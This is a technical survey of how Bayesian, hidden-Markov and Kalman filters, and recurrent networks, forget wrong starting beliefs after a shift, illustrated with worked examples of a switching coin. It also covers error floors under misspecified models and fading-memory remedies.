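The Dobrushin coefficient measures how strongly a process mixes in one step. For a finite model, the transition probabilities form a table T with one row for each current state. The overlap of two rows is the sum, over all columns, of the smaller of their two entries. The coefficient δ(T) is the smallest overlap between any two rows. It is 1 if the next state doesn't depend on the current one, and 0 if some pair of states has no possible next state in common.

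A prediction step multiplies the total variation distance between two beliefs by at most 1 − δ(T). For the coin with q = 0.01, the rows of T are (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), so δ(T) is 0.02 and the factor is 0.98. A learner that saw no flips would halve its error about every 34 steps.

But the learner does see flips, and a Bayes update can push two beliefs further apart. McDonald and Yüksel give an example with three states and three possible observations. The true belief is (0.05, 0.65, 0.30) and the wrong one is (0.20, 0.65, 0.15), a distance of 0.15. After one observation, the distance averages 0.186. Most of the increase comes from an observation that is impossible in state 3. It leaves only states 1 and 2, and the two beliefs give those states very different relative odds. The true belief in state 1 becomes 0.19 and the wrong one 0.48.

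McDonald and Yüksel prove a limit on this effect. Two things separate the learners after an update. They started with different probabilities for the states, which contributes at most the old distance. They also divide by different totals, because they gave the observation different probabilities in advance, and this contributes at most 1 − δ(Q) times the old distance, where δ(Q) is the Dobrushin coefficient of the table of observation probabilities. An update can therefore multiply the average distance by at most 2 − δ(Q). Combining both steps gives

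average distance after a step ≤ (1 − δ(T)) · (2 − δ(Q)) · average distance before it

and the filter is exponentially stable whenever the product of the two factors is below 1.

If the coin switches with probability 0.2 instead of 0.01, δ(T) is 0.4. The rows for the flips are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), so δ(Q) is 0.5. The product is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, so the average distance halves in about 7 flips and falls from nearly 1 to 0.05 in 29. For the original coin, with q = 0.01, the product is 0.98 × 1.5 = 1.47, and the theorem gives no guarantee. It gives one for this coin only if q is above one sixth.

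McDonald and Yüksel point out that their condition is easiest to meet when the observations are useless. A sensor that shows the state exactly has δ(Q) = 0 and the worst possible factor, 2, although any learner with such a sensor is right after one observation. This happens because the proof adds two differences that in fact cancel, so the condition is sufficient for stability but far from necessary.

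An older method avoids the expansion by measuring distance with the Hilbert metric. This metric takes the ratio of the two beliefs' probabilities for each state, divides the largest ratio by the smallest, and takes the logarithm of the result. For a model with two states, this is the difference in log-odds. A Bayes update adds the same amount to both learners' log-odds, 1.10 for a head or −1.10 for a tail, so it leaves the Hilbert distance unchanged, and the prediction step then shrinks it. *Forgetting of the Initial Distribution for Non-Ergodic Hidden Markov Chains* (Gassiat, Landelle and Moulines, 2008) traces this approach to Birkhoff's contraction inequality for positive operators. Atar and Zeitouni used it to prove exponential stability in 1997, and Le Gland and Oudjane extended it in 2004.

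For the coin, each prediction step multiplies the difference between two learners' log-odds by at most 1 − 2q. With q = 0.2, this factor is 0.6 per flip on every sequence of flips, not just on average. After one prediction, the log-odds lie between −1.39 and 1.39, so no two learners can be more than 2.8 apart, and any two beliefs are within 0.05 of each other after 7 flips. McDonald and Yüksel's theorem guarantees this only after 29 flips. With q = 0.01, their theorem does not apply, but the Hilbert factor 1 − 2q is 0.98, so the filter is still exponentially stable.

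The drawback of the Hilbert method is that it requires a strong assumption called a mixing condition. The chance of reaching any state must be similar, within a fixed ratio, from every current state. In a finite model, each state must therefore be reachable in one step either from everywhere or from nowhere. McDonald and Yüksel give a three-state chain, with rows (0, 0.25, 0.75), (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and (0, 0.1, 0.9), that violates this condition because the first state is reachable only from the second. But every pair of rows overlaps by at least 0.6, so their own theorem applies and gives a factor of at most 0.8, whatever the sensor.

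*Stability of Nonlinear Filters in Nonmixing Case* (Chigansky and Liptser, 2004) relaxes the assumption in another way. For a finite chain that can eventually get from any state to any other, it requires only one state from which every state is reachable in a single step. The process loses some of its memory each time it visits that state, and the guaranteed rate of forgetting depends on how often it does so.

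### When the observations reveal the state

A filter can correct some wrong starting beliefs even when the hidden state never mixes. For example, the state of the coin with q = 0 never changes, but a filter that starts by giving both states some probability will identify the true one.

An identity for KL divergence explains how far this can go in general. Kim and Mehta cite it in the following form:

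initial divergence ≥ average divergence between the two beliefs now + divergence between their forecasts of everything observed so far

The initial divergence thus limits the total forecasting accuracy the learner can lose because of its wrong start. The average divergence between the beliefs also never rises above its initial value. Suppose the coin is in state B but the learner gives B a probability of only 0.014, which is the value a filter with q = 0.01 reaches after a long stay in state A. The total loss over all future flips is then at most log(1/0.014), or about 4.3 nats. The learner loses about half a nat on each of the first flips, and at that rate it would reach the limit after about eight flips. This agrees with the recovery time in the previous section.

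Since the budget is finite, the two learners' forecasts of the next observation must eventually agree, but their beliefs about the state may still differ. Van Handel (2007), in *Observability and nonlinear filtering*, calls a model observable if no two different starting distributions produce the same distribution of observations over time. In such a model, beliefs about the state can be reconstructed, to any accuracy, from forecasts of future observations, so learners whose forecasts merge must also merge in their beliefs. In the coin example, a learner that gives state A a predicted probability b forecasts heads with probability 0.25 + 0.5b, so two learners with the same forecast must have the same b.

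Van Handel's proof covers a wide range of models with a compact (roughly, bounded) state space and doesn't require the hidden process to mix, but it gives no rate of forgetting. For finite models with noisy observations, he also shows that the filter forgets a wrong starting belief if and only if the model is detectable. A model is detectable if, whenever two starting distributions produce the same observations, the hidden processes that begin from them become alike on their own.

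Both ideas come from the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a quantity that moves by linear rules with Gaussian noise. Suppose that a quantity drifts as a random walk and a noisy sensor measures it. At each reading y the filter moves its estimate m by a fraction K of the surprise:

m ← m + K · (y − m)

The gain K settles to a value that depends only on the ratio of drift variance to sensor noise variance. If two such filters start with different estimates and receive the same readings y, each reading multiplies the difference between their estimates by 1 − K. When the drift per step has the same variance as the sensor noise, K is 0.62 and the difference shrinks by 62% per reading. When it has a hundredth of that variance, K is 0.095 and the difference halves in about 7 readings. Only the observations shrink the difference, because a random walk preserves the effect of its starting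 point.

*Duality for Nonlinear Filtering* (Kim, 2022) reviews the general conditions under which the Kalman filter forgets a wrong starting belief. One is detectability, which means that the observations must show every part of the state that would not die away on its own. For example, if a satellite's sensors miss a vibration that damps out, a wrong belief about the vibration does no lasting harm, but if they miss a slow spin that gathers speed, the error in the filter's estimate of the spin grows too.

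Extending the theory from the Kalman filter to other models on unbounded spaces has been difficult. Van Handel's 2007 results don't cover a Kalman filter whose hidden state is unstable, which he calls a major shortcoming. According to *Large-time behavior and accuracy of the Mean-Field Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2026), a later result of his fills this gap under a stronger condition called uniform observability, but results with explicit rates remain more limited. Gassiat and colleagues obtain a geometric rate for some hidden processes that never settle down, including the random walks common in target tracking and financial modelling. They mainly require that every observation be possible in every state, and that each observation narrow the range in which the state could plausibly lie.

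Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) proved a rate of forgetting for finite models that depends only on the sensors, in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a hidden Markov model in which an agent's actions influence the state. They call a POMDP γ-observable if, for any two beliefs, the distance between the resulting forecasts of the next observation is at least γ times the distance between the beliefs. In one of their examples, a sensor reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise, so γ is ½. With two states, this sensor is the coin from the earlier sections.

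Their theorem compares the correct belief with that of a learner which started with equal probabilities for all S states. After t steps,

average distance ≤ ½ · S · (1 − γ⁴)^t

where the ½ converts their distance, which runs from 0 to 2, to total variation. For the coin, 1 − γ⁴ is 0.9375, so the guaranteed distance halves about every 11 flips and falls below 0.05 after 47. The switch probability doesn't appear in the formula, so the guarantee is the same for a coin that never switches and for one that switches often. Earlier work under the same assumption had shown only that the error falls as a power of time. Golowich and colleagues describe theirs as the first exponential guarantee for general finite models that doesn't assume mixing. It also holds for any policy the agent follows, whereas a mixing condition would have to hold for every action.

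The guarantee weakens rapidly as sensors get worse. If the coin's two biases were 0.55 and 0.45, γ would be 0.1 and the bound would reach 0.05 only after about 30,000 flips. Golowich and colleagues also prove a second bound, which grows with 1/γ² instead of 1/γ⁴ but with the square of log(1/ε). They show that its dependence on γ is the best possible. This matches the coin example, where the KL divergence per flip is roughly 2γ², so evidence accumulates in proportion to γ².

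The theorem assumes that the wrong learner starts out undecided, but a learner is usually confident just after a shift. A follow-up paper, *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022), restates the result for a wide range of starting distributions. The theorem's condition also can hold only if there are at least as many possible observations as states. If the coin had a third state with a 0.5 chance of heads, a single flip couldn't distinguish that state from a 50/50 chance of the other two. A sequence of flips still could if the coin stayed in each state for a while, so van Handel's theorem may apply where this one doesn't.

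### A chain whose filter never forgets

The first section described a hidden state that moves round a cycle of four while the learner sees only whether it is odd or even. Chigansky and Liptser work out a discrete-time version from a 1975 paper by Kaijser. At each step, the state either stays where it is or moves to the next one (1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 1), each with probability ½.

Without observations, this process forgets its start quickly. After 20 steps, each state has probability within 0.001 of ¼, wherever the process began. Now suppose the process starts in state 1 or 3 and the learner sees only whether the state is odd or even at each step. The learner can then tell whether the process has moved, but not which of the two states it started in. As in the earlier version, wrong odds between states 1 and 3 therefore carry over unchanged to the two states possible at each later step,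 and the distance from the correct belief never shrinks.

The process no longer mixes once we condition on the observations. It normally forgets its starting state because the number of moves it has made is uncertain, but observing the parity lets the learner count every move. The learner then knows exactly how far the state has moved but has no information about where it started.

McDonald and Yüksel's condition correctly gives no guarantee here. States 1 and 3 have no successor in common, so δ(T) is 0. The theorem can't be applied to three steps combined, over which any two states' successors overlap by at least ½, because there is an observation between each step and the next. The model isn't observable either, since starts in states 1 and 3 produce identical observations.

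The example meets the detectability condition because the hidden processes become alike by themselves, whatever the start. Golowich and colleagues describe detectability as necessary and sufficient for every finite model, but van Handel states his result for noisy observations. This chain shows why he needs the noise. If the sensor misreads the parity once in a hundred steps, the learner can't be certain of its count. Every three-step path then has positive probability, whatever the observations, so the Hilbert argument works for blocks of three steps and the filter forgets its starting belief.

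Specialists made the mistake too. Kim and Mehta recount that the 1996 paper by Ocone and Pardoux that opened the subject relied, for nonlinear filters, on earlier work by Kunita that was later found to contain a gap. The gap invalidated the paper's main nonlinear result. Chigansky and Liptser write that several publications had assumed a step in the proof that fails for this chain. A full account of when a mixing process makes a filter stable, and when observations do, came only around 2010.

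### Beliefs of zero

Nearly all of these theorems require the true start to be absolutely continuous with respect to the assumed one. For a finite model, this means the learner must give some probability to every state that the true start allows. Bayes' rule multiplies a state's probability by a likelihood, so an update can't raise a probability of zero. If a learner with q = 0 is certain of state A, it will still give A probability 1 after a thousand tails in a row.

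The update can even be undefined. A learner that is certain a coin has two heads gives tails a probability of zero, so if a tail appears, applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero.

The prediction step can raise a belief above zero. With q = 0.01, a learner that is certain of A predicts B with probability 0.01 at the next flip, and evidence can then change that probability. More generally, van Handel shows that absolute continuity is unnecessary if the observations are noisy and the hidden process is itself random enough to spread any starting point over the state space. A belief of zero is permanent only for states that the model's transitions can't reach from the states the learner still considers possible.

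Chigansky and Liptser remark that the condition isn't restrictive, because whoever sets up a filter can start it with some probability on every state. After a shift, nobody can choose the start, because it is whatever belief the learner has reached. A learner that follows Bayes' rule exactly and sees only noisy observations never lowers a state's probability to zero in finite time, but a computer can round a small probability to zero. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, a coin filter with q = 0 that stores only b rounds b to exactly 1 after roughly 70 flips in state A, and the filter can't recover after that. Storing the log-odds instead avoids this problem.

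Giving the true state a very small probability delays recovery, though not by much. A learner with q = 0 that gives the true state one chance in a million needs 25 flips to get back to even odds.

### What the theorems give after a shift

If someone swaps the coin from state A to state B by hand and the old rules hold from then on, the filter's leftover belief is another wrong starting belief, so every theorem above applies from the moment of the swap. The time the coin spent in state A matters only through its effect on that belief. If the coin is swapped again, the theorems apply from the moment of the new swap.

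The table gives the guarantees for the usual coin, with q = 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.05. The learner's distance is measured from a filter with information about the swap.

| Source of the guarantee | Flips until the two beliefs are within 0.05 | Holds for |
|---|---|---|
| McDonald and Yüksel | no guarantee (factor 1.47) | – |
| Van Handel | finite, but unknown | almost every sequence |
| Hilbert metric | about 190 | every sequence, any leftover belief |
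| Golowich and colleagues | 47 | the average, if the learner resets to even odds at the swap |
| Running the filter | 12 | the average path |

In the last row, the leftover belief in A is 0.986. The distance falls to 0.36 after 7 flips, 0.10 after 10 and 0.03 after 12. The Hilbert guarantee is about sixteen times longer because it uses only the prediction step and assumes that step always has its weakest effect, shrinking the difference in log-odds by 2% per flip. That rate is correct for beliefs near even, but a run of tails moves both learners towards certainty of B. There, the prediction step shrinks small differences in log-odds by about 40% per flip, and even a large difference in log-odds is a small difference in probability.

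The guarantees are therefore useful mainly for showing that recovery will happen and what it depends on, but they are poor estimates of how long it takes. With exponential stability, making the tolerance ten times tighter adds a fixed number of flips, however tight it already was. This takes far fewer flips than estimating an unknown bias, because a filter with a correct model only has to estimate the current state.

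All these distances measure how far a filter's belief is from that of a correctly started filter, not from the true state. The theorems also assume that the shift changed only the state. If it changed the transition rules or the biases too, two filters that share the outdated model may still converge to each other, but the belief they reach can be wrong. Gassiat and colleagues prove such convergence for some models even when the data come from a different process.

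## What happens to these guarantees when the filter's model is wrong?

The filter's model stays correct after a shift only if someone foresaw the change and built it in, as with the coin that alternates between 0.75 and 0.25. Most real changes aren't built in this way. A bearing wears out and the machine responds differently to the same command, or a new competitor changes how customers react to a price. The filter keeps using rules that no longer hold, so each prediction can add a new error before the earlier ones have faded. Kleptsyna and Veretennikov (2015), in *On robustness of discrete time optimal filters*, warn that one can't hope for the error to vanish in this case, only for it to stay small.

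### How large the error floor can be

González and colleagues compare two filters that receive the same observations and use the correct observation probabilities. One uses the true transition rules and the other uses wrong ones. The error ε is the largest total variation distance that one prediction step can create between the two filters when they start from the same belief. If the coin switches with probability q and the wrong filter uses q′, one prediction from belief b creates a gap of |q − q′| · |1 − 2b|. This gap is zero when b is 1/2 and largest when b is 0 or 1, so ε is |q − q′|.

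Later steps then shrink or stretch this error. Prediction shrinks it by the Dobrushin factor of the previous section, which is 1 − 2q for the coin. The effect of the update is harder to pin down. McDonald and Yüksel's bound allowed each flip to push two coin filters apart by a factor of 1.5 on average. González and colleagues replace that bound with an exact identity:

average distance after an update = distance before it + covariance − remainder

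The covariance is between two quantities that depend on the observation. One is how much more likely the observation was under the wrong filter's forecast than under the right filter's. The other is the probability that the wrong filter, after the update, gives to the states it still underrates. The remainder is never negative. It comes from states that the wrong filter switches from underrating to overrating after the observation, or the reverse.

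Suppose the correct filter gives state A probability 0.5 and the wrong one gives it 0.9, so that their predicted probabilities of heads are 0.5 and 0.7. The wrong filter then gives B a probability of 0.1, when it should be 0.5. A head lowers this to 0.04, and a tail, which the wrong filter gave the lower probability, raises it to 0.25. The covariance is −0.043, the remainder is zero (as it always is with two states), and the average distance falls from 0.40 to 0.36.

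For the coin, the identity reduces to a simple rule. If the wrong filter expects heads with probability h, a flip multiplies the average distance by

0.1875 / (h · (1 − h))

This value is 0.75 if the wrong filter is undecided, 0.89 if it gives A a probability of 0.9, and 1 if it is certain. Flips therefore never increase the difference between two coin filters on average, but they do little to correct a confident one.

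With more than two states an update can increase the average distance, and González and colleagues then fall back on a bound like McDonald and Yüksel's. Their main result on the error floor assumes that no update does so. Let C be the largest value, over all steps, of the prediction factor times the update factor. If C is below 1, the average error a after t steps satisfies

a(t) ≤ C^t · a(0) + ε · (1 − C^t) / (1 − C)

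The first term is what remains of the initial error. The second is the sum of the errors made since, each of which shrinks after the step where it arises. As t grows, the bound approaches ε/(1 − C).

For example, if a coin used to switch with probability 0.08 and now switches with probability 0.1, but the filter still assumes 0.08, then ε is 0.02. The prediction factor alone makes C at most 0.8, so the error floor is at most 0.02/0.2 = 0.10. If someone also swapped the coin at the same moment, leaving the filter with an error of 0.9, the bound after t flips is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.8^t. It falls to 0.36 after 5 flips, 0.19 after 10 and 0.11 after 20, and the part above the floor halves about every three flips.

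Recovery time now depends heavily on the tolerance. The bound guarantees an average error below 0.2 after 10 flips and below 0.12 after 17, but it never guarantees an error below 0.05. The true floor may be lower than the bound's. Along the average path of this coin, the two filters differ by about 0.02 in a long stretch without a switch and by about 0.05 just after a switch.

The same ε does more harm in a world that changes slowly. If the usual coin's switch probability rises from 0.01 to 0.03, ε is again 0.02, but the prediction factor is 0.94. The flips contribute a guaranteed factor of only 0.987, because this filter can be very confident. C is therefore 0.93, and the bound on the floor is 0.28. Along the average path, the gap is only 0.03 in a long stretch without a switch, but it climbs to 0.26 on the fifth flip after a switch. By then the correct filter's probability for the old state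 has fallen below half, to 0.38, while the wrong filter's is still 0.64. The average error can be low even when the error is large in the few flips when recovery matters. If C + ε reaches 1, the bound allows any error.

Wrong rules cause no errors in situations that never arise, so González and colleagues can replace ε with the mistake measured only at beliefs the correct filter reaches. The error floor also falls if the filter's rules improve over time. With C fixed below 1, the average error goes to zero whenever the new errors do. Under stricter conditions on the updates, the two filters merge on almost every sequence if the new errors have a finite sum.

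### When the sensor has shifted too

González and colleagues assume that the filter's observation probabilities are right, on the grounds that engineers can often calibrate a sensor more accurately than they can model the system it measures. Under this assumption, two filters with equal beliefs still agree after an update. If the sensor has shifted, the update itself creates errors.

Suppose the coin's biases drift from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.6 and 0.4. A flip now carries 0.41 nats of evidence, but the filter still adds or subtracts 1.10. Starting from an even belief, one head moves the filter to 0.75, when the correct belief is 0.60. A worse fault is a sensor that starts to report heads as tails and tails as heads. The filter's transition rules are still correct, so ε is zero and the formula gives an error floor of zero, yet the filter assigns state A the probability that a correct filter would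 assign state B. With q = 0.01, after a long stretch in one state, the two filters' probabilities for A are 0.97 apart.

Kleptsyna and Veretennikov allow both parts of the model to be wrong. They prove that the filter's average error never exceeds a constant times the model error, however long the filter runs. But they don't give the constant, and they measure model error by ratios of probabilities, which makes mistakes about rare events look large. If the true switch probability is 0.03 and the model uses 0.01, the error is 1.12 on their scale but only 0.02 in total variation. They also require that no single observation has much influence, which apparently rules out Gaussian noise. They leave the proofs of two supporting lemmas to a later version. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) takes a similar approach. It adds the transition error to the relative error in each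 observation's likelihood, and a Dobrushin factor damps the total.

Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, give explicit constants. They start from a current belief and ask how the next belief is distributed under each model. The distance between the two distributions is the average amount by which one would have to move the beliefs in one to obtain the other. For a two-state model like the coin, in the units used here, their bound is

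distance ≤ 3 · (transition error + observation error)

For a coin with a transition error of 0.02 and a sensor error of 0.15, the bound is 0.51, and the sensor error accounts for 0.45 of that. The factor of 3 could not be much smaller. In one of the paper's examples, a sensor error of 0.1 moves the distribution of the next belief by 0.16, and the ratio of this movement to the sensor error approaches 2 as the error shrinks.

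This bound covers a single step. It is also for models that each generate their own observations, so it doesn't directly limit the gap between two filters that see the same data. Extending it over many steps requires each step to shrink earlier differences. Demirci and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this, which the coin meets only if q is above one quarter.

They mainly study how much an agent loses by acting on wrong beliefs. Under certain smoothness conditions, they bound the extra loss by a term for the wrong model plus a multiple of the discounted sum of all future belief errors. In the earlier case with C = 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the fading part of the error contributes at most 3.8 to this sum, while the floor of 0.10 contributes up to 10. An agent with a long horizon can therefore lose more from a small permanent error than from a large one that fades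 within twenty steps.

### Learning the new rules

A learner could get below the floor by estimating the new rules from data, provided that those rules are among the ones it considers possible. If they aren't, Bayesian belief instead concentrates on whichever candidates have the smallest KL divergence from the truth, as Berk showed in 1966.

*Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) adds a rate by bounding the total probability of all candidates that fit the observed frequencies worse than the best one by more than m nats per observation. After t observations, that probability is at most a constant times e^(−αmt), where α can be any number below 1. The bound holds for every possible sequence of data, assuming a finite set of outcomes and a starting belief that doesn't thin out too quickly near any candidate.

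The coin in the earlier example now lands heads one time in ten, but the learner considers only 0.75 and 0.25 as possible chances of heads and assumes the chance never changes. Each new flip favours 0.25 by 0.88 nats on average, compared with 0.55 if the true chance were 0.25. Starting from even odds, the learner therefore reaches 1,000 to 1 in favour of 0.25 after about 8 flips, rather than the 13 or so it would need if 0.25 were correct. Its forecast is still 0.15 too high, so neither its speed nor its confidence shows that it has recovered.

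The candidate with the smallest KL divergence does not always give the best forecast either. A third candidate of 0.01 would be only 0.09 from the true value of 0.1, while 0.25 is 0.15 away. But the KL divergence would be 0.144 for 0.01, against 0.072 for 0.25, because heads turn up ten times as often as 0.01 implies. The learner would therefore settle on 0.25.

Sometimes no single candidate fits best. If the coin's new chance of heads is 0.5, the candidates 0.25 and 0.75 fit equally well, and the learner's log-odds between them follow a random walk. After 100 flips from even odds, the log-odds are typically around 9 nats from zero, so the learner favours one of two equally wrong answers by several thousand to one. Fudenberg and colleagues give a sequence that strictly alternates between the two outcomes, on which the odds move back and forth between 1 to 1 and 3 to 1 forever.

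The theorem covers every sequence, including those that contain a shift. But its frequencies are computed over the whole record, which is why the fixed-coin learner with two known biases needed 50 new flips just to return to even odds.

The best-fitting wrong model can also depend on what the learner does. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, study agents whose actions influence the data they see. They look for steady states in which the agent acts optimally given its belief, and the belief is the closest fit to the data those actions produce. In one example, a worker doesn't realise that she is more likely to lose her job when new ones are scarce, so she becomes too pessimistic about finding work and accepts wages that are too low. The fit weights each situation by how often the agent meets it, so the same set of candidate models can lead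 to different errors under different behaviour. Esponda and Pouzo characterise the steady states such an agent can reach, but not how long it takes to reach them.

### Kalman filters that stop listening

Engineers know an extreme form of this problem as filter divergence. Besides its estimate m, a Kalman filter keeps a variance P, which states how uncertain the estimate is. For a single quantity measured directly, P determines the gain K, the fraction of each surprise by which the estimate moves:

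Predict: P⁻ = P + drift variance

Gain: K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + sensor noise variance)

Update: P = (1 − K) · P⁻

The readings affect the estimate m but not its variance P or the gain K. If the quantity is constant in the model, the drift variance is zero and the gain falls to 1/n after n readings, whatever those readings are. The filter then computes a plain average and gives each new reading less weight than the one before.

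Suppose the sensor noise has variance 1 and the quantity stays constant for 100 readings, as the filter assumes, then rises by 0.1 per reading. After another 100 readings it has risen by 10, but the estimate has risen by only 2.5 on average. The filter reports a standard deviation of 0.07 while its estimate is off by 7.5. The error keeps growing instead of leveling off, because the gain goes to zero and nothing makes old errors fade. The fault is easy to detect, since readings now land more than 7 units from the forecast on average when the filter's model predicts a typical miss of about 1, but the standard filter doesn't use these misses to set its gain.

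The usual remedies stop the variance from becoming too small. A fading-memory filter multiplies P by 1/γ before each reading, where γ is a forgetting factor below 1. In this example the gain then settles at 1 − γ instead of going to zero. Covariance inflation either multiplies the variance by a fixed factor, which for this filter is the same calculation, or adds a fixed amount, which acts like extra drift variance. The table shows how these remedies affect the errors for the rising quantity. The first row gives the errors 100 readings after the rise began, and the other rows give the values at which the errors settle.

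| Forgetting factor γ | Gain | Average lag | Error from noise (standard deviation) | Total error (root mean square) | Standard deviation the filter reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no fading) | 0.005 | 7.5 | 0.07 | 7.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Of the four, γ = 0.7 gives the lowest total error, and the filter's reported uncertainty roughly matches its actual error. Adding a drift variance of 0.13 at each step gives the same filter gain. Fading also speeds recovery from sudden changes. If the quantity jumps by 10 after the first 100 readings, the average estimate comes within 0.5 of the new value after 9 more readings with γ = 0.7, and after 1,900 without fading.

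González and colleagues give some theoretical support for erring on the side of too much variance. They prove that if both filters' predicted beliefs are Gaussian and the wrong filter's variance is at least as large as the correct one's, an update never increases the average distance between them, however far apart their means are. In their numerical example, the correct prediction has mean 0 and variance 1, and the wrong one has mean 2. One reading reduces the average total variation distance by 0.26 if the wrong filter's variance is 2, by 0.16 if it is 1 and by 0.07 if it is 0.5. If the variance is 0.1, the distance rises by 0.004. They also show that if the wrong filter starts with the larger variance, it keeps it, but only if both filters use the same transition rules. When its rules are wrong, its variance can shrink below the correct value, and inflating it is one way to prevent this.

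As with the coin, discounting leaves noise in the estimate even when nothing is changing, so the best discount factor depends on how fast the quantity drifts. If it rose by 0.01 per reading instead of 0.1, the best gain would be about 0.07, with a total error of 0.23, roughly half the error from a gain of 0.3. Choosing the factor therefore requires an estimate of the drift speed, which the original model got wrong.

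## Do recurrent networks forget wrong beliefs as exact filters do?

An engineer setting up a Kalman filter specifies how the world changes and how the sensor works. A recurrent network instead uses a trained function to update its hidden state, a list of numbers, at each observation. A second trained function, the decoder, turns that state into an estimate or a forecast. Training rewards accurate outputs on the training data but doesn't directly require a wrong hidden state to fade.

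### Contraction and the echo state property

Suppose two copies of a network start from different hidden states and then receive the same observations. The network is contracting if the distance between the copies after k steps is at most K · ρ^k times the initial distance, where K is a constant and ρ is below 1. *BoBDeLaN* (Schulze, Shenoy and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for the controller of a robot arm, and requires the same K and ρ for every sequence of observations and every pair of starting states. With K = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the distance falls to 1% of its initial value or less within 44 steps.

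The echo state property is an older version of the same idea. It comes from reservoir computing, in which the recurrent network's random weights stay fixed and only the decoder is trained. This works only if the hidden state comes to depend on the observations alone, and not on its initial value. Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, describe the property as essentially a contraction assumption. It is slightly weaker than contraction because it doesn't specify how fast the initial state's influence fades, just as a stable filter need not be exponentially stable.

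Contraction has to hold for every sequence of observations, whereas filter stability averages over the sequences that the true process generates. Contraction also concerns the hidden state, not the belief decoded from it. A coin filter that stores log-odds is contracting when q = 0.01, because each predict step multiplies any difference between two copies' log-odds by at most 0.98. When q = 0, that difference never changes, so the filter isn't contracting, but the flips still bring both copies' beliefs to the truth. A network can therefore recover from a wrong start without being contracting.

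After a shift, the network's hidden state still reflects the old distribution. If the network is contracting, the influence of that state soon fades, and the network ends up in nearly the same state as a fresh copy that has seen only the new observations. Its beliefs may still be wrong, because the fresh copy's beliefs may be wrong too.

### Why contraction alone is not recovery

A network that halves its hidden state at every flip, whatever the result, is contracting, but it forecasts a 0.5 chance of heads forever. In a less artificial case, the sensor from the previous section starts to report heads as tails. Two copies of the coin filter still converge, but on the wrong state.

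Contraction doesn't limit the delay before new evidence reaches the network either. Schulze and colleagues' robot arm picks up objects of unknown weight. A recurrent encoder compresses recent joint positions, velocities and torque errors into a short code that represents the load in the arm's dynamics model. The network's weights stay fixed, so the arm can adapt to a new object only through this code. To reduce sensor noise, the readings first pass through two smoothing filters in a row, each of which outputs α times its old value plus 1 − α times its input. With α = 0.9, the smoothed signal takes 45 readings to come within 5% of a sudden change, against 29 for a single filter. The contraction guarantee doesn't cover this delay, because it compares two copies of the network that receive the same smoothed readings. Schulze and colleagues therefore bound the encoder's sensitivity to its inputs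 separately. They report smoother motion and smaller torque errors than with an LSTM, a common recurrent network, behind the same filters.

A network can also contract too much. In *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?*, Zhang and Xu (2026) call two hidden states equivalent if they lead to the same predictions for every possible future. A correction that removes noise from the hidden state can safely erase the difference between equivalent states, but erasing any other difference loses information needed for prediction. If k of the hidden state's d dimensions affect predictions, an exact correction can remove at most d − k directions of error.

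Their simplest experiment uses a hidden state of three numbers. One stores a remembered value, and the other two carry only noise. Removing only the noise left an error of 0.108 in the remembered value. Multiplying all three numbers by 0.78 at each step also suppressed the noise, but it halved the stored value in under three steps and raised the error to 0.574.

The damage can be much worse on a harder task. Zhang and Xu showed a network handwritten digits one pixel at a time, with noise added to its hidden state. The network misclassified 10% of the digits when their correction contracted only the directions that didn't affect its outputs, and 86%, hardly better than guessing, when the correction contracted every direction equally. But a baseline network built to be contracting from the start got only 12% wrong. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from imposing contraction on a network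 that has already learned to store information another way.

Memories with a finite number of values are easier to protect from errors than continuous ones. In an eight-state machine with noisy hidden states, moving each hidden state to the nearest valid one cut the error rate from 0.67 to 0.19. Zhang and Xu prove that no decoder can do the same for a continuous quantity, because its valid states lie arbitrarily close together. Errors in a continuous memory therefore build up until new observations correct them. If each step adds an error of up to 0.01, and an observation every 50 steps halves the total, the error just before an observation can reach 1.

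The exact coin filter shrinks differences in log-odds that affect its forecasts, and it is right to do so because the coin switches. This is consistent with Zhang and Xu's rule, which applies to corrections made on top of the network's own update when nothing in the world has changed. For a belief about a changing state, the right rate of contraction depends on how fast the state changes. A network that contracts too fast discards useful evidence, and one that contracts too slowly stays wrong longer than necessary.

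### Speeding up a contracting network

Andrieu and colleagues study networks that estimate the state of a physical system from its sensors. They treat the hidden state z as moving continuously in time:

dz/dt = κ · g(z, o)

Here o is the current observation, g is the trained update and κ is a gain that sets the speed of the whole network. Their contraction condition is that the Jacobian of g (the matrix of its derivatives with respect to z) plus its transpose is at most −2 times the identity matrix. The distance between any two hidden states that receive the same observations then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−κt). In a simple cell, where each component decays at rate α and feeds back on itself through a tanh with weight λ, the condition holds if α − |λ| is at least 1.

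For a large enough gain, the hidden state converges to a fixed function of the physical state. A decoder can invert this function if the observations contain enough information and the hidden state has enough dimensions. Let ℓ be the number of time derivatives of the observation that one needs, along with the observation itself, to work out the physical state. For a vehicle with only a position sensor, for instance, ℓ is 1 if the speed matters too. With an ideal decoder, Andrieu and colleagues prove that

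error at time t ≤ c · κ^ℓ · e^(−κt) · (initial error in the hidden state)

where c is a constant. A larger gain makes the error fall faster but raises the factor in front. If ℓ is 3 and κ goes from 2 to 4, this factor grows eightfold. The bound is then slightly higher after one unit of time, but about fifty times lower after three.

The gain has a cost in decoder size as well. For a hidden state of m dimensions and a tolerance ε, a decoder suffices if its number of weights is of the order of

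(κ^ℓ / ε)^m · log(κ^ℓ / ε)

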